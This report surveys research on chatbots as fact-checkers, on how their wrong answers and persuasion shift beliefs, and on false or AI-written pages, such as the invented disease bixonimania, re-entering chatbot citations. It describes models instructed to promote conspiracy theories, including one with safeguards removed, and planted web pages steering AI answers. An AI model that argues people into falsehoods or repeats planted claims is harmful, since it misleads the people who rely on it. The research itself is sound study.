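An early experiment on chatbot fact-checks found no overall benefit. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2024) showed 2,159 US adults 40 political headlines, half of them true. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. Within each group, some saw only the headlines, some also saw fact-checks by ChatGPT 3.5, some could choose whether to see them, and some saw fact-checks by humans.

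ChatGPT was good at recognising false headlines but seldom confirmed true ones:

| Headlines | Called true | Unsure | Called false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true | 3 | 13 | 4 |
| 20 false | 0 | 2 | 18 |

The researchers measured discernment, the share of true headlines that people believed minus the share of false ones. ChatGPT's fact-checks lowered discernment by 4.5 percentage points compared with no fact-check, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Human fact-checks raised it by 18.1 points, mainly because people believed more of the true headlines.

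ChatGPT's mistakes affected what people believed. Belief in the true headlines it called false fell by 12.75 points, and belief in the false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points. The second figure comes from just two headlines and may reflect the wording of the uncertain answers. These often began by saying the event was possible, which a reader could take as partial confirmation.

ChatGPT's fact-checks also did not significantly lower belief in the 18 false headlines that it correctly labelled as false. People who chose to see those fact-checks were more likely to believe the headlines than people who did not. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the fact-checks may not be the reason.

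In a newer paper, *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (2026), He, Horne and Nevo found that a chatbot's right and wrong verdicts both had substantial effects. Across two studies, 705 US adults rated their trust in eight political headlines on a five-point scale, discussed each headline with a chatbot built on GPT-5.1, and then rated it again. The chatbot searched the web and began with a verdict of "true", "false" or "unverifiable". One version used left-leaning news sites and expressed left-leaning views, and the other did the same for the right. Participants used both versions in the first study and chose one in the second.

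The chatbots' apparent politics made little difference. In the first study only, participants' trust in a true headline rose less when the headline was politically distant from them and the chatbot confirming it seemed to be too. For false headlines, the chatbot's apparent politics did not affect how far trust fell.

He and colleagues suggest three reasons why their chatbots helped when ChatGPT had not. First, their chatbots could search the web and had instructions for fact-checking, while ChatGPT 3.5 was a general chatbot without web search. Second, their headlines were all recent, while those in the earlier experiment varied widely in age. Third, their participants could question the chatbot, while those in the earlier experiment saw only a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer.

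The newer chatbots also had an easier task because a published correction was usually available, which is not true of most new rumours. The researchers took the false headlines from fact-checking organisations such as Snopes and told the chatbots to cite such organisations where possible. The study also had no group that rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so part of the change in ratings could come from asking people again.

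### How accurate a chatbot has to be

These results allow a rough estimate of how often a fact-checking chatbot must be right to do more good than harm. Suppose a right verdict improves belief accuracy by *a*, a wrong one worsens it by *b*, and a share *p* of verdicts is right. The average effect is *pa* − (1 − *p*)*b*, which is positive when

*p* > *b*/(*a* + *b*)

If right and wrong verdicts are equally influential, the chatbot must be right more than half the time. The next table uses the average changes in trust that He and colleagues measured:

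| Headlines | Improvement after a right verdict (*a*) | Harm after a wrong verdict (*b*) | Break-even share of right verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, first study | 0.93 | 0.96 | 51% |
| False, first study | 0.78 | 0.45 | 37% |
| True, second study | 1.09 | 1.02 | 48% |
| False, second study | 0.85 | 0.27 | 24% |

The chatbots gave the right verdict on 80–91% of headlines, well above break-even, with accuracy depending on the version, the study and whether the headline was true. Using the first study's figures, a chatbot that judges 85% of true headlines correctly and the rest incorrectly would improve trust by an average of 0.85 × 0.93 − 0.15 × 0.96, or about 0.65 points.

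Chatbots may be close to break-even on poorly covered subjects. In GDI's test of such subjects, at most about 30% of two models' answers can have been corrections, which is between the break-even thresholds of 24% and 37% for false headlines. Chatbots did better in NewsGuard's August 2025 test, where they debunked 65% of false claims, well above both thresholds.

The formula leaves out "unverifiable" verdicts, which lowered trust in true headlines by 0.63 points in the first study but raised it by 0.19 in the second. The values of *b* are less certain than those of *a* because the chatbots made few mistakes. A change in trust is also only a proxy for belief accuracy.

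Accuracy does not help if people ignore correct verdicts. As *a* approaches zero, the break-even share approaches 100%. ChatGPT 3.5 correctly labelled 90% of false headlines but did not significantly reduce belief in them, so its lower accuracy cannot be the only reason for the earlier result. That lower accuracy was still a large part of the problem for true headlines. *Beyond AI advice* (2026), a reanalysis of the data, puts ChatGPT 3.5's overall accuracy at 52% when "unsure" counts as wrong.

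The break-even point compares the chatbot with no fact-check at all. If people would otherwise use a source that improves their beliefs by *s*, the chatbot must be right more than (*b* + *s*)/(*a* + *b*) of the time to do better than that source. For good human fact-checks, *s* is positive, which raises the required accuracy. The search experiments suggest that *s* may be negative when people look up a newly published false story, so even a mediocre chatbot could be better than searching alone.

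### Wrong answers that people do not catch

A wrong answer can mislead people even when better information is on the same page. For *Can You Tell Me?* (2026), Bink, Risius and colleagues asked 261 people medical questions, such as whether traction helps lower back pain, and let them use a working search engine. With only ordinary results, 65.9% answered correctly. When the researchers placed a deliberately wrong AI summary above the results, 43.2% did, and participants were about as confident in their answers as with ordinary results alone.

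The summary also made people less likely to look further. With it, 64.2% opened at least one search result, compared with 85.2% without it. Across the whole experiment, people who opened a result were right 62.0% of the time and the others 40.0%, although more careful people may open more pages. Another group saw the wrong summary along with a chatbot that coached them in judging sources but would not answer the question. In that group, 52.2% answered correctly, not significantly different from the group with ordinary results.

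Wrong advice can also make people answer when they would otherwise admit that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) ran five experiments with 3,132 people. They asked participants about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, because the model they used almost always got these wrong. In the first experiment, participants declined to answer 36% of questions when they had no AI, and 6% when they could consult it.

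The second column below comes from an experiment that also measured confidence and, for some participants, paid ten cents for each right answer and deducted ten for each wrong one:

| Condition | Said "I don't know" | Answered correctly | Average confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 17% | 28% | 29.6 |
| AI available, no payment | 1% | 10% | 75.9 |
| No AI, payment | 21% | 33% | 37.7 |
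| AI available, payment | 2% | 17% | 73.5 |

When paid, people consulted the AI slightly less often and got more answers right, but they were still far more confident than people without the AI. In the last experiment, the advice appeared without anyone asking for it, much as an AI summary does. With no money at stake, "I don't know" answers fell from 35% to 1%. These figures describe what happens when a model is wrong. They don't measure how often models are wrong, and stronger models answered many of the film questions correctly.

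To learn which chatbots to trust, people need to find out when an answer was wrong. In four experiments reported in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants discussed five questions about science, logic and probability with an AI assistant. Some assistants always argued for the right answer and others always for the wrong one. When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without that feedback, the unreliable assistant persuaded participants 48% of the time and the reliable one 38%.

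In one of the experiments that did give feedback, participants trusted AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65% of the time. Arguing for the truth gave an adviser an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. The questions were puzzles with definite answers, and people may be harder to persuade about politics. But they also get less feedback about politics, and someone who asks about the Port Ellery ambulance may never learn whether the chatbot was right.

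### Instructions to mislead

Chatbots can be about as effective at arguing people into a false belief as out of one. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four studies with 3,996 Americans. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rated their belief in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with a model instructed to argue for or against it. A separate fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

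| Model | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The experiment had no comparison group without a persuasive conversation, because earlier experiments had found almost no change among people who discussed an unrelated subject. Participants also started near the middle of the scale, so the results may not apply to committed believers or sceptics.

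GPT-5.2 was the exception, following the instruction to promote the theory in only 21.4% of conversations. It usually argued against the theory instead, so belief fell by 14.0 points. Newer models have since replaced all of these, but the contrast shows that developers can build a model that resists such instructions. Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by about two-thirds and left its ability to debunk them almost unchanged.

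Accuracy did not remove the effect entirely, because a model can lead readers to a false conclusion by choosing true facts and leaving out their context. In the quarter of conversations where the model's claims were most accurate, belief in the theory still rose by 5 to 12 points, depending on the study.

Arguments against a theory were also more likely to change beliefs by a large amount. In the first study, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Conversations against a theory also had a larger effect on what people would say in public. In the fourth study, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. The share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after a debunking conversation. It rose by less than 9 points after a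 conversation promoting the theory with Claude, Grok or Gemini, and none of those increases was statistically significant.

The false beliefs were easy to correct, at least straight away. After the promoting conversations in the first study, another conversation rebutted the model's false claims. Belief then fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. The correction was ethically necessary, but it prevented Costello and colleagues from measuring how long the false beliefs would otherwise have lasted.

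A chatbot can shift opinions without promoting a conspiracy. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports an experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters put candidates in order of preference. Participants received information biased for or against the system, in either a neutral or a flattering tone. The biased information strongly affected their attitudes, and flattery had a smaller, separate effect. People who already knew about the system were less affected. This may help explain why flattering prompts made no difference in the British trials, which used familiar subjects. The experiment did not measure false beliefs, however, because an attitude towards a voting system is neither true nor false.

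Studies have found mixed results on whether trusting AI makes people easier to influence. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more changed their minds more readily in both directions. In the voting experiment, people who already trusted AI were less susceptible to biased information, while those who generally believed machines are objective were more susceptible.

### Debunking rumours about recent events

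The same persuasive ability can work against false claims while events are still unfolding. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested this after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The experiments began three days after the Trump shooting and six days after Kirk's death. The analysis covered 472 people with conspiratorial views about the first event and 1,042 about the second.

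Some participants talked with a Gemini model that tried to change their minds about a theory they believed. Others read a list of 15 established facts, or debated with the model about whether cats or dogs make better companions. In both experiments, the debunking conversation lowered belief in the theory by about 7 points on a 100-point scale compared with the pet debate. It also lowered belief more than the list of facts did, by 5.6 and 6.5 points in the two experiments, so the advantage did not come merely from supplying information.

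Little was known about the gunman who shot at Trump, so the model relied less on facts than it does with older conspiracy theories. It more often urged caution and asked people what evidence would support their suspicions. This is encouraging, because it means a chatbot may reduce unwarranted certainty about rumours in a data void, even when it cannot find a rebuttal. But the researchers had told the model which way to argue, whereas an ordinary chatbot has to work out whether a rumour is false. Even with that instruction, the model made serious errors. In 34 conversations in the full Kirk experiment, it wrongly claimed that Kirk had not been murdered.

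### How long the effects last

The benefits of a chatbot's correction sometimes fade within days, but the evidence is mixed. In the Trump experiment, two months later, 270 of the participants with conspiratorial views answered questions about a second assassination attempt. Those who had had the debunking conversation had about half the odds of believing that only a powerful few would ever know the truth about it.

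The Kirk experiment did not repeat this success. When 872 participants answered questions about a shooting at a church in Michigan about a month later, the earlier conversation had no significant effect on their conspiratorial beliefs about the shooting. General belief in conspiracies was 3.3 points lower among people who had received the debunking conversation, but the difference shrank to 2.3 points and lost statistical significance when the researchers adjusted for which participants had returned. Both follow-ups asked about other beliefs, so they do not show how long people stayed less convinced of their original theories.

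Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, tested whether people learn to check claims for themselves. They studied about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore, using real photographs with false captions. Participants received links, a written explanation, a conversation with a fact-checking chatbot, or no help. The chatbot improved their ability to tell true from false by about a tenth of a standard deviation, which is small compared with the differences between people.

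A week later, when participants had no help, that gain had disappeared. The chatbot group had declined compared with the group that received no help, most clearly in India and Singapore. In India, the decline extended to claims the chatbot had never discussed. Jaidka and colleagues suggest that the conversation taught people to trust the chatbot's verdict instead of practising the method behind it.

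Churina, Jaidka and colleagues (2026), in *Althea*, found a similar pattern among 961 people. One version of their system guided users through the evidence without giving a verdict, and another gave a verdict with a summary. Immediately afterwards, both groups were about one standard deviation more accurate than people who had read unrelated news. Ten days later, on claims no participant had seen before, they did no better than the news readers. People who had searched for themselves, with instructions on how to check claims, kept a large advantage.

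That last result is less certain because the researchers added the self-search group in a later phase instead of assigning people to all four groups at once. It also seems to conflict with the finding that searching raises belief in false news, though the instructions may have helped people in this study, and the claims were different. A later test on new claims measures how well people spot false claims, not whether an earlier correction lasted. Someone can remember that the mayor did not sell the ambulance without getting any better at spotting the next rumour.

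Traditional fact-checks also have a mixed record. Jaidka and colleagues cite an experiment in four countries in which the benefits of fact-checking were still detectable after two weeks, and another on COVID-19 in which they disappeared within weeks. A fair comparison would give people the same correction from a chatbot, a human fact-checker or a web page, then ask them about the claim several times over the following months.

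### The missing field evidence

No field study has yet shown that falsehoods cited by chatbots in ordinary use have shifted public opinion, or that chatbots' corrections have made the public better informed. Luettgau and colleagues wrote in 2025 that data linking chatbot use to attitudes and behaviour outside experiments "remain extremely sparse". In their survey, about half of the people who had used chatbots for political information thought it had influenced their views. However, people are poor judges of such influence, and the answers do not show whether the information was false.

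Experiments alone cannot show how much chatbot falsehoods change public opinion, because they guarantee that every participant sees the relevant answer. In ordinary use, a falsehood changes public opinion only if many people ask about it, the chatbot repeats it, they believe the answer, and they still believe it after what they later hear from other people and the news. A survey comparing chatbot users with everyone else would not settle the question either, since the two groups differ in age, education and interest in the news.

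Researchers could better test this by varying exposure at random, as Agarwal and Sen did with AI Overviews, and asking participants about current false claims before and after the trial. They would probably need far more people than that study had, because few would happen to search for any particular rumour. They could instead study one rumour where it is spreading, if participants agreed to share the answers they received. Without those answers, researchers could not tell whether a change in belief came from a chatbot or from another source, such as social media or a neighbour.

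## How false answers return to the web

Most false answers reach only the person who asked. But if that person puts the answer on a website, a search engine can find it and a developer can collect it for training. A chatbot might then cite that page as evidence, even though it repeats an earlier chatbot's mistake.

In Port Ellery, a chatbot could repeat the Courier's story about the ambulance, and a resident could copy the answer into the residents' association newsletter, which goes online. The next person who asks could then get an answer that links to both the Courier and the newsletter. The newsletter would seem to confirm the Courier's story, although it only repeats that story.

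The evidence for this loop is much better at some points than at others:

| Link in the loop | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A false page shapes a chatbot's answer | Tests with planted pages, audits | Measured |
| A person repeats the answer | Invented cases in court filings, a senator's post based on an AI-drafted correction | Observed, but not counted |
| The repetition becomes a new page | Grok's public replies, articles on AI-written sites | Observed, but not counted |
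| A later search picks up the new page | Chatbots often cite AI-written pages | Measured for AI-written pages in general, not for repeated falsehoods |
| Later training picks up the new page | Models learn from web text, which now includes chatbots' answers | Inferred |

Perhaps the fullest example of the loop is the case of bixonimania, an eye disease that does not exist.

### An invented eye disease

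Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, wanted to show her students how text on the web ends up in chatbots' answers. She describes what she did in a Scientific American interview, *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. On 16 March 2024, her team published the first of two blog posts about bixonimania, an invented condition said to turn the eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. Two preprints, research papers that have not been peer reviewed, followed on Preprints.org on 26 April and 6 May.

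Any careful reader could tell that the preprints were fake. The lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, roughly means "lying loser", and the university does not exist. The second preprint, *Bixonimania* (2024), has "an r-BS design" in its title, describes its participants as "made-up individuals" and credits its funding to the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery". A reader with a little background knowledge could also notice that it gives the wavelength of blue light as 500–700 nanometres, which runs from green to red, and sorts skin into types such as Q and Z, although the real scale has six numbered types. It also cites two articles from 2023 on bixonimania, a word that the team first used in March 2024.

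Within weeks, chatbots were describing the invented disease, bixonimania, as real. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on a report in *Nature*, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition" in April 2024. Gemini said that excessive blue light caused it, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might match. Some of these replies answered questions that named bixonimania, but others answered questions a real patient might ask about blue light and discoloured eyelids.

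When Osmanovic Thunström described only symptoms, the chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis, allergies and other real conditions. They suggested bixonimania after she had ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen.

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment to show how training data shapes chatbots, but the chatbots that gave the earliest replies probably found the pages by searching rather than through training. Those replies came within about six weeks of the first blog post, and developers usually release a model months after its training cutoff. Later models could also have learned the word in training.

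In November 2024, bixonimania appeared in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed medical journal. *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024) reports on 250 patients with dark circles around their eyes at a hospital in northern India. Patients with severe circles reported an average of 6.6 hours of screen time, compared with 3.1 hours for those with mild ones. In discussing this result, the article cites the second preprint and calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition "linked to blue light exposure". The genuine finding about screen time seemed to fit this false claim.

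*Cureus* retracted the article on 30 March 2026, sixteen months after publishing it. *Nature* published its report on 7 April. Three days later, Preprints.org withdrew *Bixonimania* for "fabricated and non-authentic content", 23 months after posting it.

Several chatbots then began to give corrected answers. As late as 2025, according to Scientific American, a chatbot might have mentioned bixonimania to someone who complained of sore, itchy eyes after staring at a screen. After April 2026, a search for the word could find *Nature*'s report and the articles that followed it, which filled the data void. But the published accounts describe individual replies rather than answers to a fixed set of questions asked before and after the report, so they can't show how complete the correction was, particularly for people who describe symptoms without typing the name.

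The invented name makes this case unusually easy to trace, because any page that mentions bixonimania must derive from the four the team published. The case proves that a false page can shape chatbots' answers and be cited in a peer-reviewed journal, even with jokes in its funding statement, but it doesn't prove that the journal article drew on a chatbot's answer. Banchhor and colleagues may have asked a chatbot for references or found the preprint with an ordinary search. If they used ordinary search, the falsehood reached the journal without a chatbot, through the kind of copying of unread references that was happening long before chatbots existed.

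The last step in the loop is similarly uncertain. Osmanovic Thunström believes that the journal article made chatbots treat the disease as more credible, but she did not measure this. Companies also replaced their models several times in those two years, so a change in the answers could have had other causes.

A single planted case also cannot show how often this happens. The team picked a word with no competing pages and presented the claim as medical research, the format that most often misled the deep-research agents tested by Zhu and colleagues. A false claim about an ordinary illness would compete with thousands of accurate pages.

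### Pages that AI wrote

Chatbots already cite many AI-written pages. Allaham and Diakopoulos (*Synthetic Sources?*, 2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment, then ran the text of the cited pages through Pangram, a program that detects AI writing. Of the 19,154 pages they could read, about 16% appeared to be AI-written. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's figure is probably too low because it is a share of all the pages ChatGPT cited, including those the researchers could not read.

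The overall figure of 16% could be too low or too high. Pangram made no mistakes on 200 human texts and 200 AI texts from a standard collection. But on 105 articles from websites that journalists had identified as AI-written, it missed 31%. If it missed the same proportion of the AI-written pages among those cited, the true share would be about 23%. On the other hand, more than a quarter of the cited pages were unreadable, often because they were PDFs or images. If people made all of those, AI-written pages would make up only about 12% of the total.

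Nearly all the AI-written pages (97%) were outside the 25 most-cited websites, so excluding a few large sites would hardly reduce their number. Allaham and Diakopoulos did not check whether any of the pages began as chatbots' answers or whether they were accurate, as AI-written pages can be. Their audit shows that chatbots do not reliably filter out AI text. The loop depends on that failure, but the audit does not show that falsehoods are circulating through it.

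Some of this text appears in newspapers. Suzgun and colleagues cite an audit of 1,500 American newspapers, which found that AI had written all or part of about 9% of new articles. The newspapers rarely disclosed this, and smaller local ones used AI more. A model given the Port Ellery council's minutes could write an accurate item about the new ambulance, but one that searched the web for local news might find the Courier instead, and the county newspaper would then publish the rumour under its own name.

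Some websites publish a chatbot's answers without a person deciding to repeat them. In October 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI launched Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Musk presented as an alternative to Wikipedia, which he considers politically biased. According to *Epistemic Substitution* (2025), xAI's chatbot Grok writes and revises the articles and chooses the citations. Much of the text is reused. The fact-checking organisation PolitiFact found that the entry for "Monday" was a 96% match with Wikipedia's. It also found errors in Grokipedia's citations. The entry on the "culminating point", an idea from the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, copies most of Wikipedia's text but cites the wrong chapter of his book. Several of the references for a song by Adele are Instagram videos.

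Other companies' chatbots soon began citing Grokipedia. Engadget's *Report reveals that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 model cites Grokipedia* describes tests by the *Guardian* in which GPT-5.2 cited the site for claims about the Iranian government's ties to a telecoms company and about the British historian Richard Evans. Analytics Insight's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2 Faces Questions Over Grokipedia Citations in Responses* reports nine citations across more than a dozen questions, mainly on niche subjects. Data voids are most common on such subjects, but a test this small cannot establish a pattern.

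Heise's *ChatGPT uses Grokipedia* reports that Grokipedia has also appeared in Claude's answers, and The Verge's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia* reports the same of Google's AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini. The marketing-software company Ahrefs told The Verge that it had found more than 263,000 references to the site in its tests, though Grokipedia was still a minor source overall. These reports show AI models using text that another model wrote as a source. They don't measure how often the cited text was false, and citing an entry copied from Wikipedia may do no harm beyond hiding where the text came from.

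Content farms, websites that mass-produce articles to attract visitors, are a more worrying example. A personal blog post, *AI Search Is Being Infiltrated by Content Farms*, describes an AI search for wool dryer balls. The answer cited a 2022 study from the University of Wisconsin and a 2023 report from MIT, neither of which existed. The chatbot had found them on a cluster of sites, rather than inventing them itself. The sites' articles all cited invented research in a similar form but with different wording. Once a content farm publishes a study that a model invented, the next chatbot can link to a real page that supports the claim.

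The same post describes a demonstration on China's annual consumer-rights broadcast in 2026. A marketing system wrote more than a dozen fake reviews, endorsements and rankings for the Apollo-9, an imaginary wristband with a "black-hole-grade" battery, and posted them online. An AI model recommended the wristband within two hours, and two major platforms did so within three days. The falsehood came from a person, not a chatbot, but software wrote the pages and AI models relied on them, much as happened when the Fudan researchers paid for posts about a made-up topic. The blog post reports both episodes second-hand, and neither shows how common such pages are. The post also cites NewsGuard's count of AI content farms, which rose from 1,121 in November 2024 to 3,006 in March 2026.

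### Simulations of repeated reuse

Nobody can rerun the web with and without chatbots, so researchers simulate the loop on small collections of documents. *Spiral of Silence* (2024), an early simulation, repeatedly added text from language models to the collection that the search system used. In one version, newer models replaced older ones as the simulation went on. After ten rounds, human text made up 5.8% of the top five results on one set of questions and 19.2% on another. The search also became less likely to find the correct answer, even though the models were improving.

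A newer simulation suggests that AI text can take over search results without making the answers worse. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, collected ten web pages for each of 1,000 questions and added AI-written documents one at a time, until there were twenty for every ten originals. In one version, a small model combined the original pages into polished articles, as a content farm might. In another, a model wrote articles from scratch and swapped correct names and numbers for plausible false ones. The researchers also compared ranking the results with BM25, a standard formula based on matching words, and with a language model.

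By the end, AI-written documents made up 67% of each collection:

| Documents added | Ranking method | AI share of top ten results | AI share of citations | Correct answers at start and end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polished rewrites | BM25 | 81% | 87% | 68.2%, 67.7% |
| Polished rewrites | Language model | 80% | 82% | 68.4%, 70.2% |
| Falsified articles | BM25 | 19% | 0.5% | 68.2%, 65.6% |
| Falsified articles | Language model | 0.1% | 0% | 68.4%, 67.9% |

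The rewrites crowded out the original pages, but accuracy held up because the rewrites contained the correct answer more often (67% of the time, compared with 52% for the originals). Yu and colleagues see a hidden danger, because the system appears to work well even though nearly all its evidence comes from one kind of source. If the rewrites contained an error, there would be little other evidence to correct it.

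The result for falsified articles is more reassuring, because the model that wrote the answers almost never cited them, even when BM25 ranked them in the top ten. But every question kept its ten genuine pages, so the false articles were never tested in a data void. The simulation also did not feed the system's answers back into the collection. The rewrites always came from the original pages, so errors could not build up from one round to the next.

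*RAG Collapse* (2026) gets closer to that problem by having models retrieve articles they wrote themselves. It reports that their answers then "collapse" across different models, types of question and versions of the simulation. The models included GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The term echoes "model collapse", the decline in models trained on their own output. The real web mixes text from many models and people. The researchers say they have still to study what happens when one model retrieves another's articles, as when ChatGPT cites Grokipedia.

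All three simulations assume that AI text keeps entering the collection. They can show how a search system handles that text, but not how much of it will come from false answers or whether anyone will correct it.

### Fewer visits to reliable sites

Even without creating false pages, chatbots could make existing ones more influential by weakening the websites that publish reliable information. Agarwal and Sen found in an experiment that AI Overviews cut clicks to outside websites by more than a third. In an article about their research, they explain how this could weaken publishers. For two decades, publishers let search engines use their pages and received visitors in return. Those visits bring in advertising money and subscriptions and help publishers learn what their readers want. If an overview answers the question, the publisher still pays for the reporting but may not get the visit.

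Google has said that the remaining visits are worth more. Agarwal and Sen found no sign of this, since people who saw overviews stayed no longer on the sites they opened than people who did not. Links inside the overviews produced only about 8% of all clicks, so being cited makes up for little of the lost traffic.

If the county newspaper lost enough visitors, it might stop sending a reporter to Port Ellery's council meetings. Then no one would publish a denial of the next rumour about the mayor. The Courier would be unaffected, because inventing stories costs almost nothing.

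Researchers have measured only the first step of this argument, the fall in clicks. A two-week experiment cannot show whether publishers later cut staff or produce fewer articles. The fall also applies only to searches that produce an overview, about one in seven in the count by Xu and colleagues. Local newspapers were closing long before chatbots appeared, so it would be hard to tell how much AI summaries contributed to any further decline.

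Publishers may respond by blocking AI companies' programs, and Agarwal and Sen warn that answers could get worse if many high-quality publishers did so. Allaham and Diakopoulos cite research suggesting that reputable news sites already block these programs more often than sites that spread misinformation. Some large publishers can sell access instead, but a small newspaper has less bargaining power, even though it may be the only reliable source on its town.

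### How far one false page could multiply

Whether the loop matters depends on how many new pages it produces. A small model illustrates this, though it is not an estimate. Let *m* be the average number of new false pages that each false page leads to through chatbots. One page leads to *m* others, those lead to *m*² more, and so on. If *m* is below 1, the total, counting the original page, is

1 + *m* + *m*² + *m*³ + … = 1/(1 − *m*)

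With *m* = 0.3, one false page eventually grows to a total of about 1.4 pages. With *m* = 0.5 the total is 2, and with *m* = 0.9 it is 10. If *m* is 1 or more, the total keeps growing until something changes, such as people losing interest or a newspaper publishing a correction.

No one has measured *m*. It depends on how many answers repeat the falsehood because of the page, and on what share of those answers lead to a new page. If a page causes 300 false answers and one in a thousand leads to a new page, *m* is 0.3. AI companies have the records to estimate the number of answers, but not to follow what people do with them. Researchers could learn something about the share that lead to new pages by publishing harmless claims with invented names, as Guerra and colleagues did, and watching for new pages that use those names. They would still have to find out whether each new page took the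 claim from a chatbot or directly from the original page.

The value must also differ between subjects. It should be close to zero for a claim that thousands of pages contradict, and higher in a data void. Sites that publish AI text automatically would raise it, because no person has to choose to repeat the answer. The loss of reliable pages would also raise it, because each false page would then shape more answers.

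The model leaves out copying that does not involve chatbots, which may matter more. If forty websites reprint the Courier's story and *m* is 0.3, there will be about 57 false pages in total, and chatbots will account for only 17 of them. The model also counts pages rather than readers, though one article in a medical journal could mislead more people than a hundred posts that almost nobody opens.

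Corrections can spread in the same way. *Nature*'s report on bixonimania led to magazine articles, a podcast and an encyclopedia entry, all of which a chatbot can now find. AI helped to produce at least one new accurate page, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread False Medical Information After Experiment With Fabricated Disease* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents. Its summary, marked as AI-generated, correctly calls the disease fictitious.

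Pages that correct a false claim can still get details wrong. A fact-checking page on the website Lenz also describes bixonimania as made up, but it names two other preprint servers instead of Preprints.org. A chatbot that relied on this page would correctly tell a patient that the disease is made up but get the history of the hoax wrong.

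## Measures that reduce false citations

Developers, readers and courts can each act at a different stage of an answer. Fact-checks published in time for training seem to help models reject the debunked stories. The largest measured gains come at the next stage, when a model receives evidence that people have checked.

### Curated evidence

Some of the researchers behind the headline experiment with ChatGPT 3.5 later tested whether models check facts more accurately when given better evidence. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, gave 15 models more than 6,000 claims that PolitiFact had rated. The models had to predict each rating on PolitiFact's six-point scale, from "True" to "Pants on Fire".

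For each rating, let P be the share of claims the model gave that rating on which PolitiFact agreed, and R the share of claims PolitiFact gave that rating on which the model agreed. The F1 score is 2PR/(P + R). The researchers averaged it over the six ratings, so a model that always agreed with PolitiFact would score 1.

Without any outside evidence, standard models scored between about 0.1 and 0.3. Models that reason step by step before answering gained only 0.06 on average. The researchers then built a database of 24,451 summaries of PolitiFact articles and gave each model the few summaries closest to the claim. According to the Stanford Cyber Policy Center, this raised the best score from 0.27 to 0.90.

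The effect of ordinary web search depended on the company. Search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, about four-fifths of the gain from the database, and GPT-4o mini's by 0.35, about half of the gain from the database. Google's Gemini 2.0 models did worse with search than without it and almost never gave a link. Newer Gemini models probably don't have this weakness, since Gemini 3 models were among the best in the February 2026 news test.

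For 96–98% of claims, the summaries given to the model included one about that exact claim, with PolitiFact's verdict at the end. The model mainly had to find the right summary and copy the verdict, an advantage a chatbot rarely has in practice. The result shows that models use good evidence when they have it, but not that they can judge a claim nobody has checked.

*Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens when a curated collection has gaps. It tested Evrópuvefur, a state-funded University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union, as Iceland prepared for an August 2026 referendum on whether to resume talks about joining. Gemini models answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 articles that experts had written for the service between 2011 and 2013, and once by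 searching the web. Five social science students with a background in European affairs reviewed 449 of the answers and flagged any sources they considered unfit.

| Result | Curated articles | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Answered the question | 48.5% | 91.5% |
| Had at least one flagged source | 6% | 35% |
| Publishable with minor edits, all answers | 52% | 67% |
| Publishable with minor edits, only those that answered the question | 87% | 72% |

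The curated articles left about half the questions unanswered, partly because nobody had updated them since 2013. In most of those cases, the model replied that the material did not contain enough information. These replies count as failures in the table, but they are better than guesses. When the articles did cover a question, the reviewers found the answer fit to publish more often than with the other method. This comparison is only exploratory, because the two methods answered different sets of questions.

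The flag rates are not directly comparable either. Reviewers could flag a curated article only as outdated, and a web page only as untrustworthy or irrelevant. The 35% is also a share of answers, which had about six sources each, and reviewers flagged only about 10% of the individual web pages cited. In most cases a single reviewer made the judgment.

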